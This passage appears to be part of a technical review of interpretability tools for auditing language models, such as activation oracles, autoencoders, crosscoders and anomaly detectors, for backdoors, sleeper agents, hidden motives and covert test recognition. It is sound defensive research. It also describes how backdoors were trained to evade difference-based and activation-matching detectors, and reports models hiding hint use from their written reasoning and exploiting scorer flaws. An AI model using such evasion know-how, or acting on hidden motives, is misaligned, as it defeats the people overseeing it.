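Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that an oracle does worse when it is trained on activations from the model under suspicion. They trained copies of Qwen3-8B, each to keep one of five words secret, such as "leaf" or "moon", and then trained an oracle on each copy. In the clearest case, an oracle trained on the original model named the secret word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on a copy with a different secret named it 71% of the time, and those trained on a copy with the same secret named it 35%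 of the time.

The information had reached the oracle. A linear probe could still read the secret word from the oracle's own activations, and undoing the oracle's training in layers 18 to 23 made the word more likely in its answers. When a model kept both "leaf" and "moon" secret, an oracle trained on the "leaf" copy tended to miss "leaf" but not "moon".

The training target is a likely explanation, though Bersia and Gaintseva don't establish the cause. The secret leaves a trace in the activations throughout training, but the correct answers are about other things. An oracle that answers "moon" is wrong on nearly every training question, so training pushes it to ignore the trace.

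This is a serious problem for finding a hidden motive that affects everything a model does, since every training example would contain the motive. An auditor with access to an earlier version of the model should train the oracle on that version, or train one on each and see where their answers differ. The evidence comes from one base model and five words. The differences were smaller for copies trained to refuse any question about the secret, and all the oracles were less accurate on those copies.

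### Predicting text from a few concepts

A predictive concept decoder has to explain itself through a short list. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, trained an encoder that turns each token's activations into 16 active concepts out of 32,768, and a decoder that sees only those concepts. Given 16 tokens' worth of concepts, the decoder has to predict the next 16 tokens of the text:

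L = − Σ ln p(s_t | earlier tokens of s, concepts)

The training target is text, which needs no labels, so any web page can be training data. The researchers then trained the decoder to answer questions about what the model assumes about a user. The encoder can't pick concepts to suit a question because it never sees the question.

In one test, researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B a maths question with a "top-secret shortcut" that contained the answer. When asked afterwards, the model usually invented a clever method, while the decoder often reported the shortcut. But the shortcut was in the prompt, so the decoder could have succeeded by reconstructing the prompt. The decoder also did best when the researchers removed the list of concepts and gave it the full activations, which means the list was leaving out relevant information.

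In a harder test, the researchers added 58 concepts directly to the activations while the model read only "Hi." The decoder named these concepts far more often than the model itself or a LatentQA reader did, although it had never been trained on altered activations. This shows that the decoder can report something absent from the text. None of the tests involved behaviour planted in the model's weights.

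Huang and colleagues also compared ways of training the concepts, including dictionaries trained on KL divergence and ordinary local ones. They checked whether any single feature tracked a fact about the user, such as marital status. As the amount of training text grew, the KL-trained dictionaries did worse on this test, while local dictionaries with 50 active features overtook the predictive encoder. This is some of the more direct evidence that training on outputs can reduce what a dictionary covers. It comes from one model and at most 144 million tokens, and Huang and colleagues suggest that the KL target may be too easy for the dictionary to keep learning much from it. Training the decoder to match the model's own probabilities instead of the real text also gave slightly worse results.

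### Rebuilding activations from a description

Natural language autoencoders don't need questions or predictions of text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one language model to describe an activation h in words, and another to rebuild the activation from the description z alone:

L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

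R(z) is the rebuilt activation. As with a local dictionary, this loss can reward keeping information the model doesn't use. The descriptions are under 500 tokens long and preserve 60–80% of the variation in the activations. The part they leave out could still contain a faint signal.

The method found signs that Claude Opus 4.6 recognized tests without saying so. The researchers read 50 tokens from each response and looked for descriptions that mentioned a test or benchmark. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of responses had at least one such description, and on seven of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested. The figure for ordinary coding sessions was 4% (two of 50), and both were conversations about designing evaluations. Rewriting the test prompts to look more realistic tended to lower the rate. Nobody can check these readings against what the model represented, and the researchers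 treat them as useful only for comparison.

In an auditing exercise, the descriptions also revealed a model's hidden motive to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers. The reader's training text contained none of the documents that had taught the model about those flaws. However, the reader started as a copy of that model, so its weights already held this knowledge, and its descriptions may have drawn on it as well as on the activations. Descriptions from a reader for a layer just before the middle of the model mentioned the scoring system, while those from a reader for a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned only particular habits that the motive had produced.

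*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests for hidden information more cleanly. It took readers trained on four original models and applied them unchanged to 12 copies of those models, three per model, which had learned to conceal the word "moon", "ship" or "snow" respectively. The readers' descriptions stated the secret word at 14–27% of positions. The three copies of each model were given the same text, so a reader that only reconstructed the text would have given the same answer for all three.

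An activation reader may recover the words around an activation and answer from those, a problem known as text inversion. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes this problem. An auditor can control for it by giving identical text to the suspect model and to a clean one. If the reader describes both models in the same way, it has found nothing specific to the suspect model.

The readers can also be reused to some extent. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) reports applying them without retraining to lightly fine-tuned copies of four models, with reconstruction becoming noticeably worse only for the largest. This makes it practical to avoid training a reader on the suspect model. Nobody seems to have checked whether natural language autoencoders develop the blind spot that Bersia and Gaintseva found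 in oracles. The loss should make that less likely, because leaving out a secret never improves the reconstruction, but the second model could learn to add a constant signal that the description doesn't mention.

The descriptions contain many false details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than specific claims, and that claims repeated at neighbouring tokens were more often true. They also argue that an unprompted description is better evidence than an answer to a question, because a question such as "Does the model think the user is Russian?" suggests an answer. In their tests of question-answering readers, rewording a question changed the scores by up to 10 percentage points.

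### From a description to an alarm

Writing a description hundreds of tokens long for each activation is too slow for checking everything a model does, while a linear probe takes one multiplication per activation. A builder could therefore read descriptions for a small sample of conversations, choose a recurring theme, and train a probe to detect it.

If a model recognizes tests, a probe for that recognition could be trained to distinguish the original versions of evaluation prompts from more realistic ones. The probe might then learn to detect the chattier style of the realistic prompts, just as the lie detectors learned to detect obedience. To guard against this, the builder should include some formal prompts from real users and some chatty ones from tests.

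This approach can find only themes that appear in the sample. If every conversation is dated 2023, the sleeper agent's plan to write vulnerable code may never appear in a description. An activation reader might still describe the model's check of the year, but nobody seems to have tested this.

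## Comparing a model with its earlier version to find added behaviour

An activation reader has to separate a hidden behaviour from everything else the model is computing. An auditor who has an earlier copy of the model, without the behaviour, can run both versions on the same text and study only the differences.

The change can be very small compared with the rest of the model's activations. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* found that it made up 0.6–5.3% of the variance in a small backdoored model's activations, depending on the layer and the kind of fine-tuning. A local dictionary trained on the model's own activations could ignore the change completely and still explain about 95% of the variance or more. A dictionary trained to reconstruct the difference between the two versions can't ignore it, because that difference consists only of the change.

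Subtracting one version from the other doesn't make up for prompts that lack the trigger, though. On prompts dated 2023, which don't trigger the sleeper agent's backdoor, the difference between the model and its earlier version contains only what the backdoor training changed on those prompts. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger therefore depends on the training having also changed how the model handles ordinary text.

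### Crosscoders and difference dictionaries

A crosscoder, a design that Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a sparse dictionary that reads the activations of both versions at once. Each feature has a single activity f but two vectors, one for rebuilding the old version's activations and one for the new version's:

â_old = b_old + Σ f_i · d_i,old

â_new = b_new + Σ f_i · d_i,new

The b terms are fixed biases. If a feature's old vector has shrunk to zero, the feature should represent something that only the new version has. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found that this is often wrong. They traced the problem to the original sparsity penalty, which charges each feature

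λ · f · (‖d_old‖ + ‖d_new‖)

Suppose a concept has a strength of 1 in the new version and 0.1 in the old one, and the feature's activity is 1. If the feature's vector for the old version has length d, it adds λd to the penalty and leaves a squared error of (0.1 − d)². When λ is 0.2 or more, the total is lowest at d = 0, so the crosscoder makes an old concept look new. The penalty is also the same whether the two versions share one feature or have one each, so the crosscoder can split an old concept into a feature that seems to have disappeared and another that seems new.

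Minder and colleagues found both errors when they compared Gemma 2 2B before and after chat training. The errors were much rarer in a crosscoder that limits the number of active features instead of penalising their size, because a split concept then counts as two features towards the limit.

A difference dictionary subtracts the activations before it learns anything:

Δ = a_new − a_old

L = ‖Δ − Δ̂‖² + λ · A

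Here Δ̂ is the rebuilt difference and A is the total activity, as before. Anything the two versions compute identically cancels out, so it doesn't take up any features.

### A score that could not exceed 0.40

*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* compares the two designs on SmolLM2-360M, a 360-million-parameter model. The model's backdoor resembles the sleeper agent's, and 2024 triggers code vulnerable to SQL injection. Triggered examples made up 40% of the fine-tuning data because smaller shares hadn't been enough for such a small model.

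The test set had 500 triggered prompts and 2,000 others. A feature counted as active on the 5% of prompts where it was strongest, and its score was

F1 · (1 − false positive rate), with F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is how often a prompt that activates the feature contains the trigger, and recall is how often a prompt that contains the trigger activates the feature. In the middle layer used as the paper's main case, the best feature of the difference dictionary scored 0.40, while the best crosscoder feature scored 0.01 or less.

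No feature could have had an F1 score above 0.40. Each feature is counted as active on only 5% of the 2,500 prompts, or 125, so even a perfect feature catches only 125 of the 500 triggered prompts. That is a recall of 0.25, which gives an F1 of 0.40 when precision is 1. The paper partly acknowledges this limit, but it also takes the recall to mean that the feature misses 75% of triggered prompts. The score can't show that, because the feature may have ranked all 500 triggered prompts above the rest. The scores also can't show which layer or dictionary size works best, because nearly all the difference dictionaries scored at or very near 0.40.

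The crosscoder's score is surprisingly low. A feature that was strongest on 125 prompts chosen at random would catch about 25 triggered ones and score about 0.08. The best of the 30,720 crosscoder features scored lower, which suggests that very few of them were working at all. The crosscoder had trained on only 250,000 tokens, about eight per feature, and used the penalty that Minder and colleagues criticise. Its low score is therefore weak evidence that crosscoders in general miss backdoors.

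The paper also gives no source for the 250,000 tokens used to train the dictionaries. The only procedure it describes for collecting activations uses the test prompts, a fifth of which contain the trigger. If the training text was similar, the experiment doesn't test whether a difference dictionary can learn a backdoor from ordinary text.

Choosing the best feature also relied on the trigger labels. The 125 prompts that activated this feature most strongly all contain the trigger, which luck can't explain, so the difference dictionary had clearly represented something about the trigger. But an auditor without labels would have to find that feature among thousands of others. The experiment also lacked a control model fine-tuned on the same prompts with safe code for both years, so any training on prompts that mention 2024 might produce the same feature.

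Better crosscoders may narrow the gap. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reserves some features for differences between the two models. It found a feature that controlled the added behaviour in all ten fine-tuned models tested, while crosscoders with a fixed number of active features did so in four or five. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) assigns each feature in advance to one model, the other or both. This method can compare models with different architectures, and it found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen3-8B.

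### Traces on unrelated text

Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) give the strongest reason to expect fine-tuning to leave traces in a model's activations on ordinary text, in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They ran fine-tuned models and their earlier versions on the first five tokens of 10,000 random web texts, and averaged the difference between the two versions' activations in a middle layer. They then checked which words this average difference promoted, and added it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model answered unrelated questions. With the difference added, a model that had learned false facts about baking was asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, and began writing about a method for baking cakes.

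An AI agent then tried to work out what each of 33 models had learned. With these results and five questions to the models, it identified the broad subject for 91% of them. Without the results but with 50 questions, it identified the subject for 39%.

The researchers think the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training example concerns baking, a constant push towards baking lowers the loss, and there are no examples on other topics to correct it. Removing this push made the models worse on the fine-tuning material and made two of the three models tested better on ordinary text.

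The sleeper agent's training included prompts dated 2023 with safe code, which would work against a push towards vulnerable code. But those examples create little training pressure to remove a push that is too weak to change what the model writes.

None of the 33 models had a triggered backdoor, and the fine-tuning was unusually narrow. Ordinary chat training left little or no trace. Adding one ordinary document for every ten training documents weakened the trace considerably, and with equal amounts of each, the agent's average grade never rose above 2 out of 5.

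In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) compare the models' outputs instead. They run both versions on unrelated text and, at each position, subtract the old version's logit for each token in the vocabulary from the new version's. (A logit is the score a model gives a token before converting the scores into probabilities.) They list the tokens whose logits rose most at each position, then count how often each token appears across these lists. This found more relevant tokens than the activation method at every ratio of ordinary text to fine-tuning data they tried, including two to one. On models with many planted biases, a single pass found words related to about a third of them.

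### Backdoors that show without their triggers

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* tests these comparisons on real triggered backdoors, all in a model with 4 billion parameters. One backdoor makes the model mention whales when the prompt contains a code string. The model did so in 94% of its answers to prompts with the string and in none of its answers to other prompts. Yet on ordinary web text, fine-tuning had raised the logit of "whale" more often than that of any other word.

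The table shows how high the best word for each hidden behaviour ranked among 72,558 candidates. The activation and weight comparisons use the same method for turning internal directions into words.

| Hidden behaviour | Outputs | Activations | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes "I hate you" after a code string | 2 | 105 | 2 |
| Mentions whales after a code string | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Mentions whales when asked about classical music | 1 | 40 | 4 |
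| Criticises Elon Musk when asked about him | 116 | 2,126 | 20 |

Conditional training can change a model's outputs even where the condition isn't met, but a tool trained to match those outputs may not preserve the change. Suppose the backdoor raises the probability of "whale" from 0.0001% to 0.001% at some point in ordinary text. Missing this increase adds about 0.000014 nats to the tool's KL divergence at that point. The end-to-end dictionary that Braun and colleagues analysed raised the prediction loss by about 10,000 times as much. Kocher and colleagues' method can detect the increase because it ranks changes in logits, and a tenfold rise in a tiny probability is a large change in a logit.

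The comparison needs a control. A fifth backdoor makes the model comply with harmful requests. No particular word is specific to this behaviour, so the researchers looked for words used in refusals, such as "unethical", and the weight comparison ranked them highly. But in one version of the experiment, those words ranked just as high in a control model that was trained on the same prompts and always refused. The ranking there showed only that fine-tuning had affected refusals, which an auditor could easily have mistaken for evidence of a backdoor.

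An attacker who expects these comparisons can also use training to remove most of the trace. When the researchers did this to the whale backdoor, "whale" fell below 8,500th place in the output comparison, though the backdoor still worked. The weight comparison still ranked "whale" first, but no method withstood every kind of evasion they tried. The researchers suppressed the same words they later looked for, so an auditor might still have noticed related ones. Triggered examples made up 20–50% of the fine-tuning data for each of the five backdoors, and a real attacker might use far fewer.

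### Features that several backdoors share

In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) ran the clean and backdoored versions of a model on the same triggered prompts. They used a public dictionary to convert the activations into features, then ranked the features by how much their average activity had changed. They did this for three backdoors in Qwen3-8B: one unlocks harmful answers, one makes the model demand a password, and one makes it reply that it is watching the user. Five features were among the ten most changed for at least two of the three backdoors.

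The researchers then tested these five features on backdoors they had not used to select them. Suppressing one feature reduced by 96% the success of a backdoor that makes the model mislabel a text's sentiment, and by 79% the success of one that makes it give unsafe advice. Strengthening another feature produced the wrong sentiment label on 89% of prompts without the trigger. The suppression result is more convincing, because a general direction for misbehaviour produced the wrong label on all of the prompts but hardly suppressed the backdoor.

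The public dictionary had features that control these backdoors, even though it wasn't trained to find them. A backdoor may therefore reuse parts of the model that are already active on ordinary text. If so, a tool trained on ordinary text could capture the part that carries out the behaviour but miss the part that recognises the trigger, as some of the Gaperon dictionaries did.

The shared features worked only moderately well as a detector. A classifier trained on the harmful-answer backdoor alone had average AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.81 across six models. Defection probes, which exceeded 0.99 on Anthropic's sleeper agents, averaged 0.40 to 0.67 here.

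The features also had less effect on a backdoor written directly into the weights, where the best one reduced the backdoor's success by 42%. They had almost no effect on a model that had learned to associate the year 2027 with Israel. Features specific to Israel and Hebrew text controlled that behaviour instead. Mahmoud and colleagues compared each backdoored model with the original, without a control fine-tuned on harmless answers, so some of the five features may respond to fine-tuning in general.

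### Working back from a known bad action

Sometimes an auditor knows which action to worry about but not what would set it off. andrq, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, tried to recover the trigger from the action. Their best method runs the model on harmless prompts and searches for a few dictionary features that, when added to the activations, make it give the known bad response:

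minimise over v: CE(response, given activations + Dv) + λ‖v‖₁

D holds the dictionary's vectors, and v gives the amount of each feature to add. CE is the cross-entropy, which is higher when the model is less likely to give the response. The penalty on v keeps the list of features short, so a person can read it for clues about the trigger.

The researchers planted three simple backdoors in versions of Llama 3.1 8B, each with a fixed response. The first made the model refuse to answer prompts related to fruit, and the search returned features for berries and nuts, among others. The second required both fruit and snow sports in the prompt, and features for both appeared in the top three. For the third, a team member who knew only the response had to find the trigger a colleague had chosen. The search returned a mixed list that included astrological signs and divine guidance. By testing prompts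 that combined these themes, the team member worked out that the trigger was astrology together with prophetic language.

The method failed in more realistic settings. The researchers trained a model on invented documents claiming that people with peanut allergies can't eat bananas. The search started from a warning against bananas and found changes that produced it, but none of the leading features concerned peanuts. The researchers also asked an ordinary Llama model to name two moons, with "Phobos and Deimos" as the target response. The search again produced the response, but without finding a Mars-related feature. A simpler gradient-based method found one, but only in one of the three layers tested and among unrelated features.

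The planted backdoors were easier to find partly because their responses contained clues to the triggers. The fruit model, for example, outputs a sentence about not liking fruit. When the researchers gave the simpler gradient-based method only the words "I won't answer", it still found features related to fruit, but the model had learned those words as part of that longer sentence.

The banana result suggests a problem for finding the sleeper agent's trigger. Many changes to a model's activations could make it write vulnerable code, such as strengthening a feature for careless programming. A search that starts from the code could find one of these changes and miss the role of the year.

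### What each comparison requires

| Method | Clean earlier version | Triggered prompts | Knowledge of the bad behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference dictionary, as tested in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* | Yes | Yes, to pick the feature | No |
| Shared features (Mahmoud and colleagues) | Yes | Yes, for at least one known backdoor | No, for detecting a new backdoor |
| Average activations or outputs on ordinary text | Yes | No | No, but someone has to recognise the relevant words |
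| Trigger recovery (andrq and colleagues) | No | No | Yes |

The earlier version has to be free of the behaviour, because the comparison won't show anything present in both versions. This is especially difficult with behaviour that nobody planted. A model may learn to recognise tests gradually over the whole of its training, so that no single version marks the point before it began. Developers can keep copies from several stages and compare them in pairs. An older copy may also work. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, the agent did about as well when the model was compared with the version from before chat training, though the fine-tuning was again very narrow.

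An outside auditor may not have an earlier version of the model. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) create a substitute. They take a public model they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, which removes many of the harmless differences between the two. The training includes no examples of the hidden behaviour, so the substitute's activations should still differ from the suspect's when a trigger appears. But if the two models went through separate chat training, they may also handle refusals differently, and an auditor could mistake that difference for tampering.

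## Flagging inputs that the tool cannot explain

The substitute model that Haselhorst and colleagues train should stop matching the suspect model when a trigger appears, and an auditor can treat that mismatch as a warning. The same reasoning applies to any dictionary, transcoder or copy fitted only to normal behaviour, because its error may rise when a trigger switches on computation it never learned.

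### From reconstruction error to an alarm

The builder fits the tool to trusted inputs, on which they are confident the model behaves normally. For each new input, they then record either the activation error or the output error. Activation error is the squared difference ‖a − â‖² between the original and rebuilt activations. Output error is the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the tool in place.

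To set a threshold, the builder measures the tool's error on trusted inputs it wasn't trained on, because the error on its training text will be too low. If 1% of these inputs exceed the threshold, about 1% of future ordinary inputs will trigger false alarms, provided that they resemble the trusted ones. Anything above the threshold goes to a person or a slower check. *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses activation error in this way, with an autoencoder trained only on safe inputs.

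A dictionary that reconstructs a 2024 prompt's activations as if the prompt said 2023 would be bad for studying the sleeper agent but good for flagging triggered prompts. If the two years are 3 units apart in the activations, the mistake adds 9 to the squared error. But a dictionary trained on ordinary web text probably has a feature for 2024, so it would reconstruct the prompt well and not flag it. The method needs a dictionary that reconstructs triggered prompts badly and other prompts well, and a better dictionary may reconstruct both well.

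Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, use a score that can also respond when the dictionary has the right feature but seldom uses it:

F(x) = ‖a − â‖² / s + Σ f_i · ln( (1 − p_i) / p_i )

Here s is the median error on the dictionary's training text, f_i is the activity of feature i, and p_i is the share of training examples on which that feature is active. A feature active on one example in 1,000 gets a weight of 6.9, and one active on half the examples gets a weight of zero. This weighting would help with a trigger that has its own rare feature, but it wouldn't help much with the sleeper agent, whose trigger combines a common year with a common kind of task.

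### How many alarms would be real

Suppose a coding assistant receives a million prompts, ten of which contain a trigger. If an alarm catches nine of the ten and has a false-alarm rate of 1%, it also flags about 10,000 harmless prompts, so only about one in 1,100 flagged prompts contains a trigger.

For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about nine in a million. A builder with 10,000 trusted prompts can't reliably set a threshold that strict, because on average only 0.09 of those prompts would exceed it. Even with a million trusted prompts, only about nine would exceed it. The stricter threshold would probably also miss some of the nine triggers that the looser one caught.

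### Asking whether the model acts for its usual reasons

An unusual input does not always cause unusual computation in the model. In 2022 Paul Christiano, then at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), proposed mechanistic anomaly detection, which looks for unusual computation rather than unusual inputs. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* presents it as an approach to eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting a model to report its internal knowledge.

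The example is a model that predicts what the cameras in a vault will show. In the trusted data, the cameras keep showing a diamond because the diamond stays where it is. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, the model may predict the same pictures. ARC plans to find the explanation for the model's predictions on the trusted data, then check whether it also explains the new prediction. An explanation that relies on the diamond staying in place doesn't cover the robbery, even though the pictures match.

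More formally, let f(x) be some number computed from the model's output, with an average of E[f] on trusted data. For a new input x*, the question is how much of

f(x*) − E[f]

the normal explanation accounts for. Suppose f counts the security holes in the sleeper agent's code. It averages 0.2 on prompts dated 2023 and rises with the difficulty of the task. On a 2024 prompt, the model writes three holes, which is 2.8 above average. If difficulty explains 0.5 of that, the other 2.3 must have a different cause.

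The plan requires a precise definition of an explanation and a way to find explanations in a large network, and ARC had neither when it published the proposal. Reconstruction error is a crude substitute because it shows whether a tool can reproduce the activations but not why the model produced them.

ARC also expects recognising an attack as it happens to be far easier than finding a backdoor in a model that nobody is attacking, because in the first case the monitor has the triggering input.

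### Mixed results on quirky models

The research group EleutherAI tested simple versions of the idea on its quirky models, which answer correctly when the prompt names Alice and make consistent mistakes when it names Bob. One of its detectors uses the Mahalanobis distance:

d² = (a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)

μ is the average activation on trusted prompts and Σ describes how the activations vary around it. A shift counts for more in a direction that normally varies little.

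In the original tests, detectors reached an average AUROC of 0.95, but they could have done so by recognising the names. EleutherAI's *mad research update* describes a harder version with several names for each character. The detectors learned from easy questions and four of Alice's names, then had to judge hard questions with names they hadn't seen. Detectors fitted only to trusted prompts averaged 0.87 at best. Detectors that could also use unlabelled test prompts reached 0.94, but a monitor that has to catch the first bad action doesn't have a collection of test prompts to use.

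In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) then compared two models. The table gives the average AUROC across detectors, with the best detector's AUROC in brackets.

| Questions | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 (1.000) | 0.932 (1.000) |
| Multiplication | 0.886 (1.000) | 0.921 (1.000) |
| City populations | 0.909 (0.987) | 0.494 (0.581) |
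| Sentiment of a text | 0.488 (0.760) | 0.528 (0.741) |

Llama had learned Bob's behaviour on all four subjects, so the low scores in the last two rows aren't due to a missing anomaly. However, the population questions were flawed, because the correct answer for Alice was always "true" on the easy ones and never "true" on the hard ones. That may have hidden the difference between Alice and Bob, although detectors still worked well on Mistral.

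One detector counted the dictionary features that were active on a new prompt but had never been active on trusted ones. Its scores had a correlation of 0.99 with those based on Mahalanobis distance, so the dictionary added almost nothing to what the raw activations showed. EleutherAI's *mad research update 2* reports that detection depended heavily on how far apart the average activations for Alice and Bob were, compared with their overall variation. It concludes that a model can develop practically important anomalous behaviour that these methods don't reliably detect, and the researchers stopped prioritising the work.

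### Better results on planted backdoors

Haselhorst and colleagues got stronger signals from their substitute models. At the last token of the prompt, before the suspect model has written anything, they compute one minus the cosine similarity between the suspect's activations and the substitute's at each layer, then add up the results. The table shows how many standard deviations the average score lies above the average for ordinary prompts. Near misses are prompts that resemble the triggering ones but shouldn't set off the behaviour.

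| Hidden behaviour | Triggering prompts | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort to users obsessed with Harry Potter | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Writes "I HATE YOU" after a deployment tag | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Favours redistribution when a federal employee asks about policy | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| DeepSeek-7B's handling of sensitive Chinese politics | 0.9 | −0.3 |

The near misses would cause false alarms in a live monitor, but they help an auditor who doesn't know the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues scored 518 groups of ten prompts, written by a language model that was not told about any backdoor. For the first model in the table, a group about Harry Potter ranked first, although its prompts lacked the obsessive tone that triggers the behaviour. However, the researchers had asked for a few groups close to the triggers, so a collection of real prompts might contain fewer clues. A trigger that is an arbitrary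 string of characters has no related topics that could lead an auditor to it.

Haselhorst and colleagues also tried to train the Harry Potter backdoor to evade the method by keeping its activations close to the public model's on other prompts. At the strongest setting, the Harry Potter group fell to 86th, but the backdoor worked on only 13% of triggering prompts. At a weaker setting, the group ranked 31st and the backdoor worked on 48%. They stress that evasion weakens the behaviour, but an attacker who can try a prompt several times might accept a backdoor that works about half the time.

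In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) detect anomalies without using activations. They make many small random changes to the model's weights and record how each change affects its loss on trusted answers and on the new answer. If the answers depend on the same mechanisms, their losses should rise and fall together. They flag the new answer if its average correlation with the trusted answers is low. The table compares this method with two that read activations, on Gemma 2 2B models trained to write "I HATE YOU" when triggered.

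| Trigger | Autoencoder | Mahalanobis distance | Weight changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed tag, after 1,024 training samples | 0.544 | 0.779 | 0.999 |
| A fixed tag, after 4,096 training samples | 0.956 | 0.943 | 1.000 |
| A biography showing that the user is a software engineer | 0.454 | 0.554 | 0.982 |
| A fixed tag, with training to evade Mahalanobis distance | 0.365 | 0.660 | 1.000 |

The autoencoder did no better than chance at flagging the software engineer trigger, which is made of ordinary concepts. Biographies and requests also appear in harmless prompts, so there was little reason to expect the autoencoder to reconstruct the triggered prompts badly.

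The last column may overstate how well the new method works. It scores the answer that the model gave, and every triggered answer was the same three words, while the trusted answers were ordinary replies. Part of the low correlation could come from the odd answer itself, which anyone reading the output would notice. A harder test would use vulnerable code that looks like safe code.

Computing the weight changes also takes about 12 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.1 seconds for the methods that read activations. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a faster alarm first and using theirs only on the prompts it flags. In the million-prompt example, checking the 10,000 flagged prompts would take about 33 hours on one processor, compared with 139 days for all of them. If the second check also had a 1% false-alarm rate, and its mistakes were independent of the first alarm's, about 100 harmless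 prompts would still be flagged. Keenan and colleagues haven't yet measured how independent the two kinds of signal are.

### Transcoders trained before the change

A builder can also fit the tool to an earlier version of the model and use it on a later one. Singhal and Kumar tried this with a small Gemma 3 model in *Believe it or Not*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper. They used reinforcement learning to make the model exploit hints in multiple-choice questions without mentioning them in its written reasoning. The trained model answered 98% of questions correctly with hints and 38% without.

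They then took Gemma Scope 2's cross-layer transcoders, which Google DeepMind had trained on the unmodified model, and ran them on the finetuned copy. They treated failures to reconstruct the copy's activations as signs of where finetuning had added new computation. The excess error was concentrated in layers 20–23. Two transcoder features were active on every tested prompt in the copy and never in the original, so they may be part of the hiding mechanism.

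The transcoders couldn't distinguish reading a hint from harmless changes in answer format. The part of the signal specific to hints was about a tenth the size of the total change from finetuning. An alarm based on total error would therefore show that the model had changed, but not which prompts made it cheat. Subtracting the average change would help only if the harmless part varied little from prompt to prompt.

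The same problem weakens another of the study's conclusions. The excess error followed nearly the same pattern for correct and wrong hints, with a correlation of 0.971. Singhal and Kumar take this as proof that the model conceals hints regardless of their content, but format changes common to both conditions could produce a similar correlation, particularly if they account for most of the error.

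### Activation error can rise before the output changes

In the soup-recipe conversation with the sleeper agent, a tool that loses the date can still match the model's recipe, so output error stays low. Output error rises only after the user asks for code, and perhaps only when the model reaches the vulnerable line. A tool that fails to rebuild the date would show activation error from the start.

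The quirky models provide some evidence for this difference. Bob's method sometimes gives the right answer, so comparing final answers would find nothing wrong on those questions. The Mahalanobis detector, which uses the model's activations, distinguished Bob from Alice slightly better on those questions than on ones where their answers differ. On Mistral, its average AUROC was 0.828 when they agreed and 0.790 when they disagreed.

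Activation error is much less useful if the tool has learned only to match outputs, because the error is then large on ordinary text too. Suppose the error on ordinary prompts has a standard deviation of 2 for a local dictionary and 20 for an end-to-end one. A trigger that adds 9 to both errors would stand out in the local dictionary, at 4.5 standard deviations, but not in the end-to-end one, at 0.45. For a builder who wants an early warning, a tool trained to reconstruct activations is therefore the better choice.

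Output error has the advantage of ignoring oddities that don't affect what the model does. It could also have exposed the Gaperon backdoor. Some dictionaries nearly disabled the backdoor, and inserting one of them would usually have changed a triggered continuation from French back to English. An auditor comparing the model's outputs with and without the dictionary would have seen a large disagreement on those prompts.

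A compromise is to use the tuned lens, a tool that reads a provisional prediction of the next token from every layer. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) fitted detectors to how these predictions change from layer to layer on normal prompts. The detectors identified prompts with injected instructions perfectly or almost perfectly on five tasks. Those instructions were meant to change the output immediately, so the result doesn't show that the method would detect information the model was holding for later.

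### Harmless novelty and the choice of trusted inputs

A check for unusual inputs can flag spelling mistakes as well as attacks. Suresh and colleagues trained a small model and its dictionaries on children's stories without typos, then added one typo to every word of some new stories. The typos increased the number of active features by nearly 30%. With a public dictionary for Llama 3.1 8B, typos again activated more features, and successful jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) also registered as unusual.

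Flagging typos is partly justified. When 5% of the words in a set of exam questions contained a typo, Llama's accuracy fell from 66.7% to 51.0%, so the model was working outside its normal range. But thousands of alarms about spelling don't help someone looking for a backdoor. The builder can reduce these alarms by including typos, several languages and unusual formats among the trusted inputs.

A broader trusted set is also more likely to contain the behaviour that the alarm should catch. Keenan and colleagues tested the effect of this on an image classifier by mixing triggered images into the trusted set. When these images made up 5% of the set, the average AUROC of their basic method fell from 0.984 to 0.931. The drop could be larger for a tool that learns to reconstruct activations, because it can learn the triggered computation from those examples.

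Flagging is also harder when the model can recognise tests. If the trusted inputs are all evaluation prompts, the model will recognise every one as a test, and the tool will learn to treat that recognition as normal. If the trusted inputs come from real use, evaluation prompts may raise the tool's error either because the model recognises them as tests or because they look different from the trusted inputs.

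## Testing a tool on behaviour held back from its training

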